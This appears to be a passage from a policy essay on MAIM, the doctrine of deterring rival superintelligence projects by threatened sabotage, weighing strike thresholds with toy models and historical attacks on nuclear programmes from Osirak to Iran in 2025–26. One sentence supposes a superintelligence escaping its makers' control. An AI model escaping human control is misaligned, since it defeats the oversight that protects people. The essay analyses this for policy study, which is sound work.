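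Now suppose that the threatening state's estimate of the rival's progress can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, with every error equally likely. With a precise limit of 60, a rival that stopped at 59 would appear to be over the limit 45% of the time, and one that stopped at 50 would never appear to be over it. With the ambiguous limit, a rival at 50 would still have a 25% chance of being attacked, because it might have passed the limit without knowing it.

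A precise limit leaves less room for a mistaken strike, provided that the rival stays well below it. With a vague limit, the rival may also misjudge where the limit is, on top of the risk that the threatening state misjudges the rival. But when the evidence is poor, a vague limit has one advantage, because the threatening state can check the evidence before attacking without seeming to back down. If it had announced an exact limit, it might feel it had to attack as soon as the rival appeared to cross it, to protect its reputation.

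A precise limit on AI research is hard to draw, however. Abecassis points out that general progress can carry a project past such a limit. A company that builds a better programming model has probably also built a better tool for AI research, and its developers may be unable to predict how much better. Users can also extend a model's abilities after training by connecting it to other software. Abecassis favours earlier limits on things that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip factories or the amount of computing power in one place. These would leave more time to check a suspected violation but would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

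If other communication fails, Hendrycks and Khoja expect mild sabotage to show the rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney similarly argues that China could begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse happened. This might prevent a larger war, but it means carrying out part of the threat. The rival also has to recognize the sabotage. If its engineers blame a failed training run on faulty chips, they will not learn that their project has crossed a line.

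Delaney's own forecast also involves a good deal of actual sabotage. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. The same figures imply a 42% chance of attacks that cause such a delay, and a 17% chance that these attacks happen and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's rough estimates, but they suggest that MAIM could slow AI development without deterring anyone from starting the race.

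### Does the danger come from the race or from the threat?

Because MAIM relies on preemption and nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, Hendrycks and Khoja think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, which has itself survived despite strains on its assumptions. Mazarr thinks the difference is fundamental, because the Cold War stayed peaceful when neither side could launch a successful first strike, and MAIM would institutionalize first strikes. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The pressure to strike before a rival's project succeeds exists whether or not MAIM is comparable to MAD.

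Proponents mainly reply that this pressure would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job.

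Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race creates much of the danger. A government can fear domination and see its chance to act running out without having any doctrine of sabotage. But announcing the threat and preparing to carry it out could have opposite effects. The threat might deter a rival from attempting a recursion, which would lower the probability that its project is dangerous. The preparations would make a strike more likely to work, which lowers the strike threshold. They also expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, so that governments could easily justify it, which would lower the threshold further.

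The table gives an invented example for a government that would lose 100 if a rival gained a decisive advantage and that expects no later chance to act.

| | No announced threat | The threat persuades the rival | The threat has little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a strike works | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of a strike | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Strike threshold | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability that the project is a real threat | 30% | 15% | 25% |
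| Better choice | Wait | Wait | Strike |

MAIM could make a rivalry safer or more violent, depending on whether the threat changes the rival's behaviour enough to offset the government's lower threshold for attacking. If it does, the government waits and the rival's project is also less likely to be dangerous. If the effect is too small, the government attacks a project it would otherwise have left alone, even though that project is now slightly less likely to be dangerous.

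The incentive to strike early also depends on the kind of preparation. Covert access to a network may soon disappear, so whoever has it has a reason to hurry. MAIM's advice that states should not harden their projects gives rivals less reason to hurry, because later strikes remain more likely to succeed. In the earlier model of a closing window, the threshold for striking now was 25% when a later strike's chance of success fell from 80% to 20%. If the rival left its project exposed and the chance fell only to 70%, the threshold would be about 67%.

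This is probably the best argument that MAIM could deter without early attacks, since a government that knows it can still act next month has less reason to act today. Delaney concludes that people who prefer MAIM to a race might advise against the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more and would not need missiles. But states would have to trust each other to remain vulnerable, and a state planning a secret bid for dominance would have the strongest reason to tighten its security.

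What governments already believe also affects how much an announcement would add. Mazarr finds that neither side seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, the world has not already seen threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Covert sabotage might have escaped notice, but observers would have seen public threats.

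If Mazarr is right, announcing a doctrine of sabotage now could frighten governments that are not yet considering attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect security officials to recognize the stakes on their own. If they do, discussing redlines and agreeing on milder first responses could make an existing danger easier to manage. States could in principle hold those discussions without preparing to attack each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that discussions alone would be enough, because wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

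## What have states done when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon?

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project for fear of superintelligence. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which rivals also feared before the programmes had produced a weapon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes such attacks as relatively rare, although states have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. Governments have also considered attacking and decided against it.

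### The Soviet bomb

Fear of a rival's bomb drove the first nuclear weapons programme, the Manhattan Project. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, describes the project as an American race against a supposed German bomb programme. In 1943 the Allies sent Norwegian commandos and later bombers against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German reactor experiments. Late in 1944 American investigators learned from German papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The United States continued its programme and tested a bomb the following July.

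After World War II, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test, but the test came in August 1949. A president who had relied on that estimate and planned to strike in 1951 would have missed the chance by two years.

According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, advocates of preventive war never got "a serious hearing", mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. There were also military reasons. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender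 or keep its army out of Western Europe.

The debate over preventive war intensified after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace", and the government disavowed his remarks. Days later the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. President Eisenhower privately raised the question of preventive war again in 1953, but his administration formally rejected it the following year.

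The moral and military objections both favoured restraint, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The United States and the Soviet Union then avoided a nuclear war, though the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest that luck helped.

### The Chinese bomb

China is a better test of American restraint, because in the early 1960s it was far weaker than the Soviet Union and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". The director of his arms control agency remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities.

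*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that US officials did more than discuss action against China's nuclear program, though Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions as mere talk. Officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and asked the Soviet Union to join them in action against China. When the Soviets refused, they discussed a raid by Taiwanese commandos. In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied measures ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on China's weapons facilities, but found "no guarantee" that any would make China accept a nuclear test ban.

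US intelligence on China's nuclear program was poor. Important sites lay deep inside China, where U-2 spy planes had difficulty reaching them, and satellite pictures were intermittent at first. US Air Force analysts thought that China might test a bomb in late 1961, while the CIA expected 1963. Analysts also assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium, and learned only after the test that it used highly enriched uranium. In 1962 the CIA still had not recognized that a plant at Lanzhou was built to enrich uranium. An attack on plutonium production could therefore have left China able to build its uranium bomb.

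Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made much of the case for restraint. He accepted that China would get the bomb but argued that this would not change the balance of power in Asia. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the view in one of his studies that even long-range Chinese missiles would not remove America's "basic asymmetry" of strength. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) cites a summary of another Johnson study, according to which the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme, and China could rebuild it. In another paper, Johnson warned of lasting political damage.

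In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone, but were still interested in joint action with Moscow. The Soviet government remained unresponsive, and Johnson was campaigning for election. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Johnson told his officials to stay calm, and his administration looked for ways to slow China's further progress through trade controls.

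By then, American officials were almost certain that the weapon was coming, so *p* in the earlier model was close to 100%. They held back partly because Robert Johnson had persuaded many of them that the loss, *L*, would be tolerable. America's own nuclear forces made this argument much easier to accept.

Five years later the Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack, either.

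### Osirak, 1981

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed he had only weeks left to bomb the Osirak reactor in Iraq. His government expected it to start operating in July or September 1981, after which an attack could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Israel also had an election due on 30 June, and Begin feared a new government would not attack. Neither deadline depended on when Iraq might have a bomb. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought Iraq would need five to ten years to make enough material for one, but Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one or two years.

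Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, but Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

The effect of the Osirak raid on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is still disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found, in *Revisiting Osirak*, that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced the Iraqis onto a slower and technically harder route to a bomb. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

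Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money after the raid. It presents the attack as an example of the "preventive war paradox", the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term for a military success that leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. On this account, Iraq might have obtained a bomb if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on the American-led war that wrecked the programme.

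Defenders of the raid reply that it gave the world those ten years, and that if Osirak had survived, Saddam might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making his job easier.

The effect of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor depends on what Iraq could otherwise have done with it. The reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for weapons, and if Iraq had tried, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped providing fuel. Braut-Hegghammer has strong evidence about how the covert programme began. It is less clear that the raid left Iraq closer to a bomb in 1991, since Iraq might later have decided to build a bomb even if it had kept the reactor.

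### Syria, 2007

Israel's next attack on a reactor had a better result. In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building one at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for separating plutonium from its fuel. Bush declined, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that September.

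The United States and Israel had much of the same evidence, but Israel had more to lose from a Syrian bomb. Suppose that both governments put the probability of a weapons programme at 30%, and that a strike would have an 80% chance of working and mean a loss of 20 units for whichever country carried it out. If a Syrian bomb would be a loss of 50 units to the United States and 200 to Israel, a strike would be worthwhile for the United States if the probability of a programme were above 50%, and for Israel if it were above 12.5%. The United States would then be right to wait and Israel right to strike, even if they agreed completely about the intelligence.

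Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not publicly acknowledge its role until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to ignore the attack. Syria was also poor and relied on foreign help, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. A richer state with its own nuclear engineers could have started again.

### Iraq, 2003

American intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion, after Western governments had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 war. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993) found that the coalition began bombing with two nuclear sites on its target list. UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. In 2002 American analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

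In October 2002, President George W. Bush said that the United States could not wait for final proof that "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". His administration called its policy preemption, but Iraq was not about to attack, so the 2003 invasion was preventive. In a joint estimate that October, US intelligence agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

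Aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy were an important part of the nuclear case. Most of the agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets, and were right. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began within two weeks.

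The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search for weapons of mass destruction, reported in 2004 that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. He had hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, and he kept others unsure of what he had, partly to deter Iran. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

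The Silberman–Robb commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed US intelligence agencies' conclusions about Iraq's weapons, but its mandate did not cover how politicians had used those conclusions. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry (2016) found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options.

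Many separate reports had seemed to confirm one another, but analysts had interpreted them all on the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, so a lack of evidence could look like good concealment. They made the error described earlier of treating related signs as independent evidence. The inspectors were an independent check, but the invasion began before they had finished. More than 4,000 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed.

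### Iran, 2025–26

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a nuclear weapon within months or a year. Israel also had a temporary military advantage, since it had damaged Iran's air defences the previous October and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. Iran could have repaired some of this damage if Israel had waited. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

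Before the attack, US intelligence agencies thought that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon in about three to six months if it tried, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The agencies also believed that Iran had stopped working on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts argued that it had secretly continued important parts of that work.

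Officials disagreed within days about how much the strikes had achieved.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency (preliminary) | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| Director of the CIA | June 2025 | Key sites destroyed and rebuilding would take years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | A delay of many years |
| US Defense Department | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |

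President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but US intelligence agencies later estimated that Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a weapon. By that estimate, the strikes had added between three and nine months.

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and replacing them could well take years. But Iran already had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs if enriched further. A government that wanted one bomb quickly might need only a small hidden plant and part of that stockpile.

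The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Trump again said that a main reason was to stop Iran from getting a bomb. After two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one was still nine months to a year. US forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, although Israel also hit some nuclear sites. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said that Iran's uranium was probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs to reach.

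These estimates may understate the damage. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, said that Israel's killing of leading scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has argued that Iran is now less able to defend its nuclear sites if it rushes to build a weapon.

The strikes also made it much harder to know what Iran was doing. Before June 2025, inspectors visited its facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They returned to many of the undamaged sites later that year, but not to the bombed ones. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that by November 2026 they had lost access to nearly all of Iran's declared facilities except the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA could not say where the enriched uranium was or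 whether Iran had diverted any of it.

Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the IAEA about in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the IAEA has since noticed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels where it believes Iran keeps enriched uranium. The traffic could be a sign of a secret effort to build a bomb or of routine work at a damaged site, and since the attack inspectors have not been able to go and look.

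The conflict has not ended either. A truce in April 2026 and a memorandum in June did not last, and the United States was striking Iran again in July. At the time, US intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The United States launched further strikes in November. In early December, Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to attack again once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

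### A preemptive strike in 1967

The Six-Day War belongs in a separate category because Israel's government said it expected the Egyptian forces in Sinai to attack soon. Egypt parked its aircraft in the open, and Israel had only a few airfields, all within minutes of enemy territory by air, so whichever side struck first could destroy much of the other's air force on the ground.

On 5 June Israel sent nearly all its combat aircraft against Egyptian airfields, keeping about a dozen back to defend the country. They destroyed around 300 Egyptian aircraft that day, and Israel won the war in less than a week.

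Egypt was probably not about to attack. Its armed forces had planned an air attack for late May, but President Nasser called it off. American intelligence considered the Egyptian deployment defensive and expected Israel to win quickly whoever attacked first. Nasser expected an Israeli attack but chose not to strike first, partly because he did not want the United States to blame Egypt for the war. He seems to have underestimated how much his air force would lose.

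Egypt then built concrete shelters for its aircraft and, with Soviet help, a dense network of anti-aircraft missiles. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Its chief of staff proposed a preemptive air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Israel had much better evidence of an attack than it had in 1967, so *q*, the probability of being attacked, was close to 100%. But an air strike could no longer disarm Egypt, and Israel now held Sinai as a buffer.

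The contrast fits the argument that protected forces reduce the gain from striking first. But Meir's main stated reason for holding back was that Israel would need American help and might not get it if it fired first. Israel gave up less by holding back because of the shelters, and concern about blame probably decided the matter.

### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled a dataset of every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that this was more likely when the two states had been in violent conflict before, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests were far apart. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier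 violence. This confirms the calculation but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified their cases.

All three conditions applied to the United States and China in 1963. They had fought in Korea, Mao's government was highly autocratic, and the two governments opposed each other across Asia. American officials seriously considered attacking but did not. The conditions may therefore be better at predicting when a government will discuss an attack than when it will launch one.

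In a working-paper version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also disputed the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation keeps states from attacking. They concluded that governments will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. Israel's raid on Osirak fits this conclusion well. But few of the states building their first bomb could threaten retaliation close to what the United States or China could carry out today, so the data provide little evidence about how well such a threat would deter an attack.

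Preemptive wars appear to be much rarer. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter classified only three of the 67 wars between states since 1816 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War. He found other motives even in those three. He argued that the political damage of being seen as the aggressor often outweighs the military advantage of striking first, as Meir's decision in 1973 illustrates.

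*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, classifying 19–33% of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars as preemptive or preventive. Its best estimate is 29%, or about 23 wars. The two counts are compatible if most of these wars were preventive. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the rules for deciding what leaders were trying to do.

Neither count measures how dangerous a particular crisis is, because governments choose when to fight. Three wars out of 67 is about 4%, but it is more useful to compare the three wars with the number of crises in which both sides feared an attack and had vulnerable forces. Three wars would mean a 30% risk per crisis if there were ten such crises, but only 1% if there were 300. There is no agreed list of these crises, and some may be missing from history books because frightened leaders backed down early.

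The results of past strikes can also mislead, because governments may attack only the programmes they expect to damage easily. If eight out of ten such attacks caused a useful delay, the same attack might have worked only twice in ten tries against the programmes they left alone. Cases of restraint are selected too. American officials accepted a Chinese bomb after deciding that they could live with it, so their experience does not prove that every rival's weapon would be tolerable. Covert sabotage is also easy to miss, especially if the target blamed an accident.

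### Weak targets, wrong estimates and short delays

Iraq in 1981 and 2003, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 were all weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The clearest exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, even though Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Iraq was already under heavy attack by the American-led coalition, so it had less to lose than a state at peace.

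A target can discourage an attack without a large nuclear arsenal. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The CIA thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but the more certain danger was its artillery within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would cause more than 50,000 American and nearly 500,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped start negotiations that led to a freeze at the reactor. The deal collapsed after eight years, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

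Analysts overestimated the danger from Germany in the early 1940s and Iraq in 2003, and underestimated the Soviet Union in 1949 and Iraq before 1991. These mistakes did not always determine what governments did. The US Air Force's premature warnings about China led to no attack, while a confident but mistaken estimate about Iraq helped start a war. Better intelligence would not always have favoured waiting, either. If American leaders had known in 1948 how close the Soviet bomb was, advocates of preventive war would have had a stronger argument for acting at once.

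Attacks have usually delayed nuclear programmes without ending them. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike may halt a programme temporarily but drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It says the risk is greatest when the target already has advanced nuclear skills. Iraq after 1981 fits that description, and its programme ended only after a much larger war, followed by years of inspections and sanctions. Iran may fit it too. Syria is the best counterexample to the general pattern.

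Waiting also had a downside, since the Soviet Union, China and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. None of them has used these weapons in war or gained a decisive advantage from them, and the Soviet Union and China soon faced American forces that could retaliate after an attack.

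## How strong is the motive to attack a rival's AI programme?

Past attacks on weaker states are a poor guide to whether the United States or China would use force against the other's AI programme. Burdette and Demelash at RAND instead listed the conditions that make preventive war attractive and asked how AGI would affect each one. After examining three scenarios, they concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but they also identified beliefs that would raise it.

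Their framework has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes war and extreme demands that the rival might make once it was stronger. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

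### When the odds are highest

The expected shift has a size, a speed and a duration. Size and duration together determine how much a state would lose if its rival got AGI first. Suppose the state would lose either 10 or 30 a year while its rival led, and the lead would last either 3 or 10 years. As in the earlier model, the state would lose 20 by striking, the strike would have an 80% chance of working, and the state could strike only now.

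| Loss per year | Length of the lead | Total loss | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 years | 100 | 25% |
| 30 | 3 years | 90 | 28% |
| 30 | 10 years | 300 | 8% |

A government that expected a rival's AI project to produce a large and lasting lead would strike even if it thought the project had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. If it expected the lead to be small and brief, it would strike only if it were almost certain that the project would succeed.

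The speed of the shift determines how long the government can wait. Suppose the government in the last row can also strike a year later, once it knows whether the threat is real. If the shift is slow and a later strike would still have a 70% chance of working, its threshold for striking now is 40%. If the shift is fast and the chance would fall to 20%, the threshold is 10%.

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of their paper, Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever develops it first. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up.

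A larger feared loss can also lead a government to choose a more severe attack. Suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that the threat is real. Covert sabotage would lose it 5 units and have a 20% chance of stopping the project, while a missile attack would lose it 60 units and have an 80% chance. If the feared loss is 100, sabotage brings an expected net gain of 5 and missiles an expected net loss of 20, so the government does better with sabotage. If the feared loss is 300, missiles become the better choice, with an expected net gain of 60 compared with 25 for sabotage.

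Expectations about the rival's behaviour can outweigh all of this. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but never Britain's, although Britain tested a bomb twelve years earlier. If a rival with a decisive lead could inflict a loss of 100 but has only a 10% chance of doing so, the expected loss is 10, and a strike that causes a loss of 20 is never worthwhile. If the chance is 90%, a strike is worthwhile once the probability of the rival gaining such a lead exceeds about 28%. A government that has already decided its rival is hostile therefore needs much less evidence about the technology to justify a strike.

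### Would the leader or the laggard attack?

MAIM assumes that the state behind in the race will threaten the leader. But Burdette and Demelash found that an attack was relatively more likely to come from a state that already had AGI and was trying to preserve its monopoly.

The leader may be more willing to attack than the laggard. It may have better cyberweapons and defences, perhaps because of its AI, so an attack would be more likely to work and it would lose less by attacking. It has also seen what AGI can do, while a state without one has to rely on forecasts and stolen documents. Suppose the laggard would lose 100 if it were dominated, but would lose 40 by attacking, with a 50% chance of success. Attacking is worthwhile only if it thinks it is more than 80% likely to be dominated otherwise. The leader might put the loss of its monopoly at only 50, but if it would lose 20 by attacking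 and has an 80% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile once it thinks that loss is more than 50% likely.

The leader also has less need to attack. If its advantage were decisive, it could probably get its way by threats. If the advantage kept growing, a rival that reached AGI later might still be too weak to matter. A leader would be most tempted to attack if it thought its monopoly was valuable but temporary. The Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before 1949 saw their nuclear monopoly this way.

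This counts against the view that the danger will pass once somebody has won the race. It also gives the side that is behind another reason to act early, since that side may expect to be the next target.

### False beliefs have the same effect as true ones

Every quantity in the framework is a leader's estimate. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government might attack because it feared that a rival would soon be able to launch a disarming first strike, even if AI could never make one possible.

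Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Explaining how powerful AI may become helps leaders prepare, but the leaders they convince are also the most likely to consider an attack. He suggests that the future of conflict over AI may depend on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", Silicon Valley slang for believing that AGI is near and will change everything.

Keeping leaders uninformed would be a poor solution to this problem. They would probably find out anyway, from a crisis or a rival's announcement, and would then have less time to check what they heard. Their other beliefs also affect the motive to attack. A leader who expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control has reason to stop a rival, but also to negotiate and to slow AI development at home.

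RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a RAND paper, says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. A leader who worries mostly about the worst case is more likely to feel that pressure than one who demands proof.

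It is hard to tell what the two governments believe. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely, but notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. These doubts weaken the motive to attack for now, but they could disappear suddenly. If Chinese leaders changed their minds only after an American company had started recursive self-improvement, they would recognise the threat when the time left to attack was already running out.

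### Could AI cancel nuclear retaliation?

The largest estimates of loss depend on the belief that superintelligence would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. James Fearon disputes this in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against its missiles. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test a solution under real conditions. The nuclear power can also respond with decoys, random movements, computers kept off any network, and other ways of delivering a weapon.

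A disarming strike is difficult even when the attacker is very likely to destroy each weapon. If the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60%, assuming the outcomes are independent. If the defender also has 100 mobile missile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying every launcher is only 37% under the same assumption.

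Missile defences would have to stop any missiles that survived the attack. If one surviving submarine fired 16 missiles and the defences had a 90% chance of stopping each, there would be an 81% chance that at least one got through. A leader who valued dominance at 100 and put the loss from retaliation at 10,000 would have to be more than 99% sure that the whole plan would work. It would be very hard to become that confident without a test, even with a superintelligent adviser.

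Fearon concludes that even a state with huge AI-driven advantages in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine social cohesion with mass propaganda. Bombing a rival state's data centres would do little to reduce either danger if the necessary models were already widely available.

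Some analysts are less confident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews their warnings that AI could weaken a deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers, building a leak-proof missile defence, or attacking the command systems that nuclear forces depend on. An attack on command systems is the most serious challenge to the arithmetic above, because it could stop many weapons at once. If none of the ten submarines could receive an order to fire, they would no longer have ten independent chances of surviving.

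States have prepared for losing contact with their nuclear forces. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. Such arrangements make it harder to disable a deterrent by cutting its communications, though an attacker might still hope to corrupt software that all the submarines share.

The speed of progress also matters, because submarines last for decades. In a thought experiment published in February 2026, OpenAI imagined that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the technology would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's planned life.

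A government could not replace such a fleet quickly. But in the thought experiment, only the search for submarines speeds up. AI might also help submarine designers make quieter vessels or convincing decoys, and the ocean may not carry a detectable signal over long distances, however much research is done. OpenAI used the factor of ten to illustrate a problem, not as a forecast.

Some of the dispute is about what "superintelligence" means. Rendall and colleagues cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think it would have powers humans have traditionally attributed to gods. On that view, asking whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being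 improbable.

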